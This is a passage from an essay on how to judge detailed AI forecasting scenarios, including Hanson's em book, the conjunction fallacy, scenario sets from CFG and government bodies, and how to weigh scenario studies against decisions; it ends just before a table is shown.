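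He also argued that alignment work would matter much more if AI came early, and that early AI was more likely to be prosaic. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance that AGI arrives within 15 years. The chance that it is prosaic is 40% if it arrives by then, and the chance of prosaic AGI is 5% otherwise. The overall chance of prosaic AGI is then 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 12%. Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work is perhaps ten times as important if AI arrives within 15 years. If we give the early cases ten times the weight, prosaic AGI accounts for 30% of the total weight.

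Some people preferred to put off safety work until they knew what powerful AI would look like. Christiano replied that the benefit of waiting was limited. Suppose each possible design needs completely different safety work, and the most likely design has a 25% chance of being built. Researchers who prepare for that design now have a one in four chance of doing the right work, so knowing the design in advance would make their work at most four times as productive.

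In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, Hanson said it was too early to put much effort into AI risk, because people would know more later and could use the resources then. He compared such early work to people in the year 1000 working on nuclear war or social media addiction.

The same objection seems to apply to a book about ems, which could also have waited. Hanson could answer that one book takes few resources and that ems are a concrete design, which he considers the usual starting point for useful work on future problems. But the hundred-books argument doesn't show that anyone should write the book now, because it has no premise about timing.

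Hanson and Christiano disagreed mainly about dates. Hanson thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, while Christiano saw a significant chance of it within 10 to 20 years if prosaic AGI was possible. The type of system Christiano chose to study looks like a good choice so far, since the leading systems of the mid-2020s are large trained networks. He was less accurate about training. He expected reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, to be the main method, but developers train language models on enormous amounts of text first and use rewards afterwards.

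Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, studies a type of AI that nobody has built. "Brain-like AGI" would learn and think by principles similar to the human brain's but wouldn't copy any particular person, so it isn't an em. By assuming this type, Byrnes can use neuroscience the way Hanson used social science.

Byrnes published a revised version of his work in January 2026 and describes the changes in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. In his account, the cortex learns nearly everything from scratch. The hypothalamus and brainstem supply innate drives, such as hunger and an aversion to pain, and all other human desires come from these directly or indirectly. The drives work like the reward function in reinforcement learning, which scores what happens to the system. Developers of a brain-like AI would have to write its reward function, and Byrnes says nobody knows how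 to write one that would make the AI care whether people live or die.

He expects little about language models to carry over to brain-like AI. He argues that language models mostly follow instructions sensibly because most of their abilities come from imitating human text, and that this method wouldn't work for an AI that learned as a brain does. If he is right, researchers could make language models perfectly safe and still be unprepared for brain-like AI.

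Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AI in 5 to 25 years, though he says it could arrive earlier or later than that. He thinks it is absurd to wait until we are more than 99.9% sure of a catastrophe before trying to prevent it, and calls such waiting a reversal of Pascal's wager. Waiting for that much certainty lets a tiny chance of a false alarm decide what we do, rather than a tiny chance of an enormous reward.

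The case for giving brain-like AI a large share of effort depends on his view that language models won't get there first. In a June 2026 update to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he stood by that view but regretted the word "plateau". Chess engines get better with every release, he wrote, but they won't take over the world. Language models might likewise keep improving at some things while remaining bad at others that matter more.

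As stated, the view is compatible with any amount of progress on tasks that language models already do fairly well. One test Byrnes has proposed is whether a language model can start a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. Even someone who expects language models to pass that test could give brain-like AI a 5% chance of coming first and want a few people to study it.

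### Do people just study what is easy?

In *Rah Simple Scenarios*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that choosing to study ems because economists can analyse them is like looking for lost keys under the lamppost because the light is better there. He says the keys probably aren't under the lamppost, but that it is a good place to anchor a mental map before searching in the dark.

Hanson gives the example of a forecaster studying possible wars over the next century. Even if a war between India and Pakistan is more likely than not, it is simpler to start from a future with no major wars, and then add that war or one between China and Taiwan. Economists similarly start with competitive markets because supply and demand are easy to analyse there. Ease can't be the only criterion, because the easiest world to forecast is one in which an asteroid has killed everyone. He would choose some features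 of a scenario because they are likely, some because they matter to the question, and the rest for simplicity.

Sandberg's model can also include how easy a scenario is to study. If the same effort on the unlikely scenario produces three times as much insight, we multiply its payoff by three, and its best share of effort becomes proportional to (3 × 0.1)² instead of 0.1². In the earlier example, this raises the share from 1.2% to 10%. So ease is a legitimate reason to study a scenario, as long as the scenario has a real chance of happening or its conclusions carry over to others that do.

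Hanson's wage argument applies to any software that can do every job and be copied cheaply, but his predictions about marriage and other human habits don't.

### How finely should we divide the future?

Commenting on Hanson's defence of simple scenarios, one reader accepted that economists have to simplify, but objected that a list of scenarios may leave out the one that happens. Even if the list is complete, whether a scenario qualifies for study can depend on how finely we divide the list. If ems have a 5% chance of coming first, they pass Hanson's threshold for deserving a book. If we list a separate scenario for each of ten countries that might develop them, each could have a 0.5% chance and fall below the threshold.

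Sandberg's model has the same problem. Suppose we divide the scenario with a 10% chance into ten versions with a 1% chance each. The sum of their squares is 0.001 instead of 0.01, so their combined share of the effort falls from 1.2% to about 0.12%, although nothing about the world has changed. This happens because the model assumes that work on one version is worthless for the other nine. With logarithmic returns, the ten versions together still get 10%. Spreading effort evenly is more sensitive to how we divide the scenarios, because ems get half the effort on a list of two types of AI and a fifth on a list of five.

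We can avoid this by asking how much of the future a study would inform. Hanson does this in a passage of his book that Sandberg's review quotes. He gives his exact scenario much less than a one in a thousand chance, but expects his analysis to be relevant to a large set of similar scenarios. He expects it to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10% once he allows for the chance that they don't. Dividing the set into more detailed scenarios doesn't change these percentages, because the probabilities still add up to the same total.

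The 1% threshold makes much more sense when applied to these clouds. On this reading, ten books about ems in ten countries would mostly repeat each other, and one book could cover all ten countries. But Hanson was judging the usefulness of his own book, and "usefully informed" is vague enough that another reader could put the figure far below 10%.

### Should severity count?

By the hundred-books argument, two equally likely scenarios deserve equal study, even if one would slightly change office work and the other would kill everyone. But Hanson told AI Impacts that futurists should study scenarios roughly in proportion to how likely they are, with some extra weight for extreme consequences.

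In Sandberg's model, we can multiply each scenario's payoff by how much is at stake. If one scenario has a 90% chance and the other has a 10% chance but nine times as much at stake, the two deserve equal effort, whether returns to effort are square-root or logarithmic.

This is hard to apply when the stakes are very large. In *My adventures in demonology*, Sandberg looks for a probability below which we could ignore a risk. Bostrom argues that human extinction would prevent more than 10^46 possible future lives, so even a 10^−46 chance of extinction means an expected loss of at least one life. Sandberg says that investigating every risk above that level would be a lot of work. Some risks are even less likely, such as every human dying of natural causes within the same year. He also mentions the philosopher Martin Peterson, who argues that no such boundary exists.

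In practice, nobody can distinguish a probability of 10^−46 from one of 10^−30, because the chance of an error in the calculation is far larger than either. Severity is a more useful guide when people can also roughly estimate a scenario's probability, as in Christiano's argument for preparing for early AI.

Counting severity may hurt Hanson's case more than it helps. He doesn't think AI would destroy much more of the future's value than other scenarios would, but readers who share Yudkowsky and Soares's fear that superhuman AI would kill everyone will want to give most of the extra weight to other AI. If ems have a 2% chance of coming first and other AI has a 98% chance, ems would need 49 times as much at stake to justify equal effort. To justify one book in a hundred, they would need about five times as much at stake with square-root returns, but only about half as much with logarithmic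 returns.

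## What added detail does to probability and to belief

Even if ems deserve a book, it doesn't have to be as detailed as Hanson's. He makes hundreds of claims about the em world. Each added claim makes the complete description less likely to be right, but it can also make readers more confident in the description, because they tend to find detailed stories more convincing.

### The conjunction rule

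By the *conjunction rule*, several claims together can never be more probable than any one of them. Every future in which ems arrive and crowd into cities is also a future in which ems arrive, so "ems arrive and crowd into cities" can't be more likely than "ems arrive". In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) call this perhaps the simplest law of probability and point out that it holds whether or not the claims are independent.

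To find the probability of a story with several steps, we multiply the probability of each step, given that all the earlier ones have happened:

**P(whole story) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 given step 1) × P(step 3 given steps 1 and 2) × …**

Suppose a story has ten steps, and each is 90% likely once the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If each step is 80% likely, the probability falls to about 11%. So even if an author is right to expect each step given the ones before it, the whole story can still be unlikely.

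Adding claims to a forecast doesn't make the individual claims any less likely. Suppose a book contains 66 independent claims and each is 90% likely. The chance that all are true is slightly below one in a thousand, but on average about 59 will be true. A reader who wants to know what will happen to wages doesn't need the chapter on marriage to be right. If the conclusion about wages follows from three of the 66 claims, it is at least 73% likely (0.9^3), however many other claims the book contains.

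### When multiplying gives the wrong answer

People can also use the rule to dismiss a scenario too quickly. They list its steps, give each one a modest probability, multiply, and get a tiny number. The multiplication is only valid if they estimate each probability assuming the earlier steps have happened.

As an invented example, suppose engineers need ten technical advances to make an em, and there is a 50% chance that neuroscience will progress quickly. Each advance is 95% likely if it does and 25% likely if it doesn't. Each advance then has an overall probability of 60%, so a critic who multiplies ten of these together gets 0.6%. But the probability of all ten is 0.5 × 0.95^10 + 0.5 × 0.25^10, or about 30%, fifty times as high. The critic has overlooked that each success is evidence that neuroscience is progressing quickly. Once engineers have made one advance, the next is about 80% likely,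 and after two, the next is about 90% likely.

Multiplying probabilities as if events were independent can also make a story look too likely. If there is a 50% chance that every government effectively bans copying ems, and a 50% chance of a billion ems by some date, multiplying gives a 25% chance of both. But the ban would make a billion ems almost impossible, so the real chance of both is close to zero.

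A critic can also lower the estimate just by splitting the same story into more steps. If we divide each of the ten 90% steps in two and give every half 90%, the total probability falls from 35% to 12%, although the story hasn't changed. To keep the total at 35%, we would have to give each half about 95%. Anyone reluctant to call a step more than 90% likely will therefore get a low probability from any long list.

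Even when the multiplication is right, it gives the probability of the story, and the ending may be much more likely than that:

**P(outcome) = P(story) + P(story fails) × P(outcome given that the story fails)**

Suppose a ten-step story ends with most people unable to earn a living by working, and each step is 80% likely given the earlier ones. The whole story has an 11% chance of happening. If the same outcome has a 40% chance when the story fails, its total probability is 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.4, or about 46%. An outcome can therefore be much more likely than any one story that leads to it. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this point when they say that the ending of their book doesn't depend on the route.

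People easily underestimate the chance of an outcome that can happen in many ways, because no single way makes a good story. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a careful plan, which can succeed through a series of likely steps but can fail in many unlikely ways. If a plan has seven steps, each 90% likely to succeed given the earlier ones, it has a 48% chance of working. Failure is then slightly more likely than success, but the chance that the plan first fails at any given step is at most 10%. Someone who compares the best story of success with the best story of failure will be far too confident in the plan.

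### How detail affects belief

Tversky and Kahneman first showed the problem in a word-listing task. Students had a minute to list seven-letter words. Those asked for words ending in "ing" listed 6.4 on average, while those asked for words with "n" as the sixth letter listed only 2.9, even though every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. When people estimated how many such words four pages of a novel would contain, the median answer was 13.4 for words ending in "ing" and 4.7 for words with "n" as the sixth letter. People seem to judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, and a more specific description can make examples easier to think of.

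A plausible cause can also make a more detailed description seem more probable. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second can't be more probable, but 58% chose it. For another group, the man over 55 was a different man, also picked at random, so his age had nothing to do with the heart attack. The share of wrong answers fell to 29%, so much of the original error came from the link between age and heart attacks.

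To see whether this also happens with forecasts, the researchers asked people in 1982 about events in 1983. Each person saw either an outcome alone or the same kind of outcome with a possible cause, and rated its probability on a nine-point scale from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. Some were students, and the others were attendees at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of whom were professional analysts.

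| Who answered | Outcome alone | Average estimate | Outcome with a cause | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 245 students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people | 3.1% |
| 115 forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations completely | 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations completely | 0.47% |
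| The same forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |

The averages are geometric means, so a few very high answers affect them less than they would affect ordinary averages. In each case people gave the more detailed event a higher probability, and the difference was statistically significant. For Poland, the estimate was more than three times as high.

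The difference for oil was smaller. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people who read about a large fall in consumption think of higher prices anyway, so mentioning the prices adds little. This fits their finding with invented crimes, where adding a motive made a killing seem more likely if the motive was plausible but not obvious. If that also holds for AI scenarios, readers should be most careful with a plausible causal step that they hadn't thought of.

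Each group of forecasters saw only one of the statements, so those who read about the diplomatic break had no reason to exclude an invasion that nobody had mentioned. In his essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky therefore rejects the objection that they took the statement to mean a break without an invasion.

The two averages are inconsistent, since a break in relations must be at least as likely as a break together with an invasion, but the experiment doesn't show which estimate was wrong. Some forecasters may not have considered an invasion of Poland until they read about it, and then realised that it was one of the most likely ways for relations to collapse. In that case, their higher estimate could be the more sensible one, and the other group's 0.14% could be too low because nobody had reminded that group of the possibility. Neither the invasion nor the break happened in 1983, but both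 groups had expected that, so the outcome doesn't settle the question either.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is *given* its cause than how likely the two are together. A break in relations would be quite likely after an invasion, and people may start from that high figure and not lower it enough. Readers of conditional forecasts are especially at risk of this mistake. A reader who thinks there is a 2% chance that ems come first, and an 80% chance that most people would then lose their livelihoods, should give the two together a probability of 1.6%. But after reading a whole book about ems, they will find the 80% much easier to remember than the 2%.

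Researchers dispute how general these errors are. Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* that the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many of them, including conjunction errors, disappear when questions are about frequencies instead of probabilities. For example, asking how many of 100 men have had a heart attack makes it easier to see that the men over 55 who have had one are only some of the men who have. Forecasters could similarly imagine 100 possible versions of the next decade and count those in which each event happens. But they would have to invent those versions, whereas a health survey is based on real men.

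### Imagining one future or several

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. The psychologist John Carroll reported in 1978 that he had asked people, before the 1976 US presidential election, to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave him a better chance than those who imagined a Ford victory did, even though imagining the result gave them no information about how people would vote.

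Imagining several futures may not correct the overconfidence that comes from imagining one. In a 2005 book, Philip Tetlock, who studies the accuracy of expert forecasts, described scenario exercises with political experts. After the experts had worked through a range of possible futures in detail, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to more than one. Each future seemed more likely once they had thought about how it could happen, and they didn't lower the probabilities of the others to match.

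If an expert gives three mutually exclusive futures probabilities of 50%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, so the inconsistency is easy to notice. Dividing each by 1.2 gives about 42%, 33% and 25%, which is consistent but still biased if the expert imagined some futures more vividly than others. Rescaling also assumes that the three cover every possibility, which is seldom true of forecasts about AI. Someone who reads a single scenario gets no such warning, because any probability up to 100% is consistent by itself.

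In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a report for the Brookings Institution, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) apply this kind of research to scenarios about AI and war. They expect policymakers to find a scenario more likely the more vivid it is and the more events it contains. They also warn that officials who commission several scenarios may still fix on one and judge everything else against it. A frightening scenario can make people ignore its probability altogether.

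Montgomery and Nelson base these warnings on general research about judgement and didn't test how officials respond to AI scenarios. People who have months to study a scenario and hear objections to it might do better than someone filling in a questionnaire. But the forecasters in Istanbul were professionals, and many had used scenarios in their jobs, so professional experience alone doesn't seem to be enough protection.

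### Hanson's cloud of similar futures

Hanson accepts that his exact story almost certainly won't happen, but he still expects the book to usefully inform at least 30% of futures if its key assumptions hold, and at least 10% overall. Sandberg's *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em* calls the scenario a vivid prototype from somewhere in the middle of a range of possibilities.

A scenario that never happens could still be useful. In the invented example of the contract lawyers, competition brings wages down to $5 an hour when there are a million em lawyers. If a law allowed only 400,000 of them, that scenario would be false, but a reader who understood it could quickly use the same reasoning about demand to work out that the wage would be $12.50. Hanson, on Overcoming Bias, favours competitive markets as a starting point partly because many variations are then just changes in supply or demand.

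A forecast is easier to adjust for some details than for others. A cap on copying changes one number in the wage calculation. But if engineers learned to redesign ems so that they never wanted friends or time off, a reader couldn't adjust the chapters on em friendships in the same way and would have to start again.

Hanson's two percentages also imply something about futures in which his assumptions fail. Let *q* be the probability that the assumptions hold, and *r* the share of the other futures that the book informs. If we treat his lower bounds as exact, then:

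**0.30 × q + r × (1 − q) = 0.10**

If the assumptions have a 10% chance, they contribute only 3 percentage points of the 10. The other 7 have to come from the 90% of futures in which the assumptions fail, so the book must inform about 8% of those. The less likely the assumptions are, the more the book has to say about worlds without them:

| Chance that the assumptions hold | Share of the other futures that the book must inform | Share of all its useful cases in which the assumptions fail |
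|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 8% | 70% |
| 2% | 10% | 94% |

A reader who gives the assumptions a one in three chance can accept both of Hanson's figures without believing that anything in the book applies to other types of AI. For a reader who gives them 2%, nearly all of the book's value depends on *carry-over*, meaning that its conclusions still hold if a different type of AI arrives. Hanson said "at least" both times, so he isn't committed to any row of this table. For instance, if the book would inform 60% of the futures in which its assumptions hold, a 10% chance of those assumptions would contribute 6 percentage points, and the book would need to inform only about 4% of the other futures.

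An 8% share is plausible, because the wage argument alone could easily help us understand more than 8% of futures without ems. But that argument would fit in a few pages, without the details about cities, small bodies and early risers. If only the wage argument applies to those futures, it supports Hanson's claim that the book is useful, but not the decision to make it so detailed.

### Could anyone check whether a book informs the future?

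"Usefully informed" is too vague to check. After the event, readers can pick out useful points or mistakes in almost any long book about the future, depending on whether they are sympathetic to it. A fair test would need a comparison group. We could have some people read Hanson's book and others read an economics textbook of the same length, then ask both groups to forecast wages, growth and migration as advanced AI spreads.

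For example, suppose the question is whether the median wage will halve within ten years. Hanson's readers say 70%, the others say 40%, and it does halve. A common way to score forecasts is to square the distance from the truth, so Hanson's readers get 0.3² = 0.09 and the others get 0.6² = 0.36. Lower scores are better, so the book helped on this question. But if the AI turned out to be language-model agents, readers who expected it to want wages and time off might do worse on other questions than people who had never heard of ems, so the test would have to count those questions too.

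Even a perfect test would cover only one future. If the book informs 10% of futures, there is a 90% chance that it won't inform ours, so failure would be little evidence against Hanson's estimate. We could learn more by scoring the percentages from many scenario books, as we do with weather forecasts, but few such books give any.

We could run another test now. Forecasters who hadn't read the book would write short descriptions of 100 futures, with the number of each kind in proportion to how likely they thought it was. We would then give other people one of these descriptions with some facts missing, and see whether reading the book helped them fill the gaps. The result would only be as good as the forecasters' ideas about what is likely, and they might share Hanson's mistakes, but it would still be better evidence than an author's opinion of his own book.

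### Do specific stories help people think?

People who forecast AI disagree about whether to write detailed scenarios. L Rudolf L (2024) argued in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that AI able to replace human labour would give societies less reason to care about people and entrench those who already have power. Two commenters on the post, on the forum LessWrong, discussed whether to settle their disagreements by writing scenarios.

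One of them wasn't completely opposed to writing a scenario but doubted that it would help. He thought the range of possible futures gets harder to map the further ahead we look, so he found scenarios over longer periods less meaningful, and even misleading. If he wrote one, readers might think he was confident in a particular path when he wasn't.

The other commenter replied that writing a scenario doesn't require believing that the future is predictable. He said people often think better when they work through a specific story, and telling one sometimes shows them that they have missed an important consideration or assumed something implausible. For example, he thought power was unlikely to pass quickly from humans to AIs unless the AIs seized it, partly because whenever he tried to imagine a quick and peaceful handover, the story didn't make sense. If the sceptic could tell such a story,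 he thought, the two of them could more easily find where they disagreed.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the objection is mainly about what readers will infer from a scenario, while the reply is about what two people can learn by writing and criticising one. Tversky and Kahneman's results support both. A detailed story can make a forecaster too confident, but it can also remind her of a cause she had overlooked.

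But the reply also has a weakness, because someone might fail to tell a convincing story about a peaceful handover for either of two reasons. The handover may be unlikely, or, like the failure of the seven-step plan, it may be able to happen in many ways that are each too improbable to make a good story. One coherent story shows that an outcome is possible, but failing to think of one is fairly weak evidence that it's impossible.

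### Which uses of detail survive

The conjunction rule gives scenarios one legitimate use, which is to set a minimum probability for the outcome they describe. Suppose someone gives mass unemployment by 2040 a 1% chance, but gives 5% to a story in which companies replace most of their office staff with language-model agents and mass unemployment follows by that date. Since the story includes the outcome, the outcome must be at least as likely as the story, so she has to raise the 1% or lower the 5%. To decide which, she should ask how likely she would find each step without the rest of the narrative.

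Detail also helps us find contradictions. A forecaster might assume that ems run 1,000 times as fast as humans and that they work in teams spread across the world. Neither assumption looks strange alone, but they conflict when we describe a meeting between New York and London, about 5,600 kilometres apart. Light needs 37 thousandths of a second for the round trip, which an em would experience as 37 seconds. That delay would make conversation impractical, so the forecaster has to drop one of the assumptions. This is a reason to write out even scenes that nobody expects to happen exactly as described.

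Scenarios can reveal practical gaps in the same way. Montgomery and Nelson describe Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise in which American policymakers had to respond to an imaginary smallpox attack. It exposed conflicts between state and federal authorities and a shortage of spare hospital capacity. The shortage was real however unlikely a smallpox attack was, and it would have mattered in many other epidemics.

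Detail doesn't help a forecast when the author uses it to make an outcome seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman compare this to a lawyer who fills in guesses about the motive or method. Each guess makes the case more coherent but the full account less probable. An AI scenario that explains which laboratory builds the system, who steals it and how the president reacts may be easier to believe than "someone will probably steal an advanced AI system", but it can't be more likely. Evidence for the extra steps can raise the probability of theft. Without such evidence, the story shouldn't raise a reader's estimate of that probability unless it shows a route the reader hadn't considered.

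Planning for a single story can do more damage than just believing it. Montgomery and Nelson cite Nancy Kanwisher's claim that in 1960, 90% of the nuclear war scenarios at RAND, an American research organisation, began with a surprise attack on the United States, even though such an attack was highly unlikely. Planners had some reason to focus on it, because it would have been extremely destructive. But in her view, preparing for it led governments to keep weapons on hair-trigger alert and build decision-making systems designed entirely for speed, which made an accidental nuclear war more likely.

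## How to judge whether a detailed scenario is useful

Working out a future in detail can reveal a contradiction or a cause that a forecaster had overlooked, but it can also make an unlikely future seem likely. How convincing a story feels doesn't tell a reader which of these has happened. Six questions are more informative:

1. Does the author state the defining assumptions?
2. Can a reader trace each conclusion to them?
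3. Do the main conclusions survive small changes in the assumptions, or does the author say which changes would overturn them?
4. Can anyone check some of the claims early?
5. Would any decision change?
6. Does the scenario add something that a plain trend or a rival scenario doesn't?

A scenario can do well on all six questions even though it almost certainly won't happen as written. The question about decisions matters most to someone preparing for the future, and the others mostly help them judge how far to rely on the answer.

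### Assumptions and conclusions

*The future of AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), contains five scenarios for policymakers, each with two endings and a list of baseline assumptions. In "Plateau", CFG assumes that extra computing power brings little improvement once developers have used up the good data on the internet, and that synthetic data doesn't solve the problem. It also assumes that agents keep failing at long tasks, that businesses adopt AI slowly and that investors lose interest in ever-larger projects. Because CFG lists these assumptions, a reader who thinks synthetic data will work can see which one she disagrees with.

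Suppose a writer describes robots caring for most elderly people by 2035, but doesn't say whether this happens because robots have become cheap or because governments pay for them. A reader can't tell what would make this scenario wrong, or whether it could apply to a poor country.

Montgomery and Nelson suggest that a scenario should change as little about the present as possible and avoid "heroic assumptions" about technology or politics. This keeps the number of assumptions small, but anyone who followed the rule strictly would miss a technology that changes quickly.

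Listing the assumptions helps only if the author sticks to them. Both endings of "Plateau" begin in 2027, when a leading company trains a model with five times as much computing power as any public model. In "A bright winter", the new model is only slightly better, AI share prices collapse, and people keep using the cheap systems they already have. These events follow fairly directly from CFG's assumptions.

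In "Decentralised mayhem", the new model works reliably over much longer periods, a rival releases a similar one, and criminals use altered copies for a wave of cyberattacks. That could happen, but it conflicts with the assumptions that increasing scale no longer brings much improvement and that agents have fundamental limits. It also assumes that the company's new training method works. A reader can start estimating how likely the cyberattacks are by judging how likely that method is to work.

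### Changing the assumptions

Suppose a forecaster concludes that companies will replace call-centre staff with language-model agents. A human costs $20 an hour and an agent doing the same work costs $4. Someone also has to spend six minutes checking each hour of the agent's work, which adds $2 and brings the total to $6.

The total would rise from $6 to $14 if the agent cost $12 instead of $4, or if checking took 30 minutes instead of six. The agent would still be cheaper than the staff in either case, so a forecaster who changed one assumption at a time would call the conclusion robust. But if both assumptions are wrong, the total is $22 and the company keeps its staff. To pass the test, the forecaster must report this result along with the $6 estimate.

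CFG found a conclusion of this kind while revising its own work. According to its account of the method, early drafts had an escalating AI race between the United States and China lead to acute conflict. Some experts who commented thought that both countries might act more cautiously and remain rivals for a long time, so CFG wrote both endings. Readers of the early drafts could easily have thought that a race naturally leads to war. The final version shows that the result depends on how governments behave.

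### Early checks

In the scenario "Plateau", progress has slowed further by late 2026, so readers can start judging the scenario well before it ends in 2029. Early evidence was against it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 RAND report, cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, could complete about half of the software tasks that take people nearly five hours, which was above the earlier exponential trend. A prediction like "AI will play a growing role in working life" is hard to test because almost anything that happens will seem to confirm it.

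A scenario's early correct prediction is good evidence for it only if rival scenarios made that outcome less likely. Suppose a reader gives a scenario a 5% chance, and its author makes a claim about next year that is 90% likely to come true if the scenario is right. If the claim does come true, the scenario's probability rises to only about 5.6% if the claim was 80% likely under the alternatives, but to about 19% if it was 20% likely under them.

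Some of CFG's scenarios share their opening text until an event separates them, so a correct prediction in the shared part doesn't favour any of them over the others. Scenarios with different numbers can also be hard to tell apart at first. The computing power of the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in CFG's slowest scenario and 3.5-fold in its fastest. After a year, the two differ by a factor of only 1.4, which outsiders might struggle to detect because companies don't always publish these figures.

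Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of AI 2027, recommends looking for the point where two scenarios diverge. He told the journalist Jasmine Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025) that two people who have each written even a page with dates can find the year in which they start to disagree. They then know what to argue about and when they will learn who was right.

### Would anyone decide differently?

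A detailed scenario can change a decision. For example, a finance ministry that relies on income tax might read a scenario in which wages fall while profits rise, and draft a tax on profits that it could introduce quickly. A scenario about life under AI governments in 2150 probably wouldn't change the ministry's budget.

A scenario can change a decision for the worse, so to judge whether it is worth the effort, we have to count what happens when people prepare for it and something else occurs. Here is an example with invented numbers. The "broad class" is all futures in which the scenario's defining assumptions hold, whatever the details. In the "near variants", one of the assumptions fails but much of the preparation is still useful.

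| What happens | Chance | Effect of having prepared | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The broad class | 5% | gains 30 | +1.5 |
| Near variants | 15% | gains 10 | +1.5 |
| Anything else | 80% | loses 2 | −1.6 |
| The study itself | certain | costs 1 | −1.0 |
| **Net value** | | | **+0.4** |

The study is only just worth doing. The exact story has a 0.1% chance, so it contributes 0.001 × 30 = 0.03 of the 1.5 from the broad class. Proving that the story can't happen exactly as written therefore removes very little of the study's value, as long as the rest of the broad class is still possible.

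Other objections are much more serious, because modest changes to the numbers reverse the result:

| Change | Net value |
|---|---|
| The broad class has a 3% chance, and other futures 82% | −0.24 |
| Preparation gains 7 instead of 10 in near variants | −0.05 |
| Misdirected preparation loses 3 instead of 2 | −0.40 |
| The study costs 2 instead of 1 | −0.60 |
| People notice early that they were wrong, so misdirected preparation loses only 1 | +1.20 |

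Nobody can reliably distinguish a 3% chance from a 5% chance for most AI scenarios, so this calculation will rarely settle whether to commission a study. It is more useful for finding what to improve. A planner can't do much about the chance that ems come first, but she can often choose preparations that she could stop with little loss, and use early checks to decide when to stop.

It can make sense to act on a study that wasn't worth commissioning, because once the study exists, its cost no longer counts. Preparing is then worth 1.4, and still worth 0.76 if the broad class has only a 3% chance.

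Scenarios also vary widely in how much work they take. Kokotajlo says that AI 2027 took about five people more than half a year, but he has also run exercises in which people write a scenario in three hours and spend the next hour reading each other's. Because the shorter exercise takes so little time, it can be worthwhile even if it changes very little.

Montgomery and Nelson describe officials making opposite mistakes with small probabilities. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, American agencies had warnings that aircraft could be used as weapons but didn't act because they thought such a plot highly unlikely. Later, under the "one percent doctrine", officials treated a 1% chance of a threat as a certainty, which Montgomery and Nelson connect to the excessive alarm about Iraq's weapons programmes. In the example, rounding the 5% down to zero gives a net value of −1.2, while treating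 it as a certainty gives +29.

### What the scenario adds

The gains in the table must be measured against what people would have done without the study. If a simple graph would have persuaded them to do a third of the same preparation, only two thirds of the 1.4, or about 0.93, is due to the study, which is less than the study cost.

The work on AI 2027 produced an idea that would have been hard to get from a graph. The team occasionally played war games, and in one game the players used very capable AIs to design reliable lie detectors for humans. The United States and China could then question each other's leaders every day about whether anyone was breaking a treaty, which made a treaty much more credible. But the president also used the detectors to test people's loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo says his team hadn't been thinking about lie detectors until then.

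The game gives someone who works on AI treaties a technology to watch for and a reason it could be dangerous, though it doesn't show that such detectors are possible. A writer adds much less by taking a graph of AI progress and attaching a product name and launch event to each point.

### One scenario or several?

Scenario writers have long disagreed about whether to describe one future or many. Herman Kahn, a strategist who worked at RAND in the 1950s, popularised scenarios in defence planning by writing out how a nuclear war might start, escalate and end. In the early 1970s, planners at Shell, led by Pierre Wack, gave managers several possible futures for the oil market, including one with a sharp rise in prices. Prices did rise sharply in 1973, and Shell became the standard success story for the method. But Shell is a single case, and we don't know how it would have done without the scenarios.

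To build a modern set of scenarios, CFG began with 25 features of the world that could affect major decisions about AI, then cut these to nine that were fairly independent of each other. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times as fast. The nine questions have 2^9 = 512 combinations of answers. CFG discarded the combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised them with help from 20 experts.

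Deciding which combinations to discard takes a lot of judgement. For example, CFG treats a government race between the United States and China as unrealistic unless AI can speed up research in this way. This rules out one pair of answers to two of the nine questions, which removes 128 of the 512 combinations. But CFG's definition of a race includes both governments investing over $10 billion to get ahead, which they could easily do before the technology was ready.

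CFG also left out futures in which powerful models are free to download but nobody misuses them on a large scale. It considered misuse more relevant to policy, though it didn't think these futures were unlikely. This is a reasonable choice for a planning exercise, but it means a reader can't estimate the chance of disaster by counting how many of the ten endings are bad, and CFG deliberately gave no likelihoods.

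Governments have adopted similar sets of scenarios. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents the four OECD scenarios that appear in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The OECD says they draw on expert opinion and its trial indicators of AI capability. In the United Kingdom, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) developed its *AI Scenarios 2030* with two other government bodies. It wants departments to use these scenarios as a shared baseline, and says they aren't predictions and the future may combine parts of all of them.

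A set is most useful for finding out whether a plan depends on one particular future. Suppose a ministry can either retrain people for software jobs or set up a flexible fund for anyone who loses work. The benefits, again invented, depend on how AI develops:

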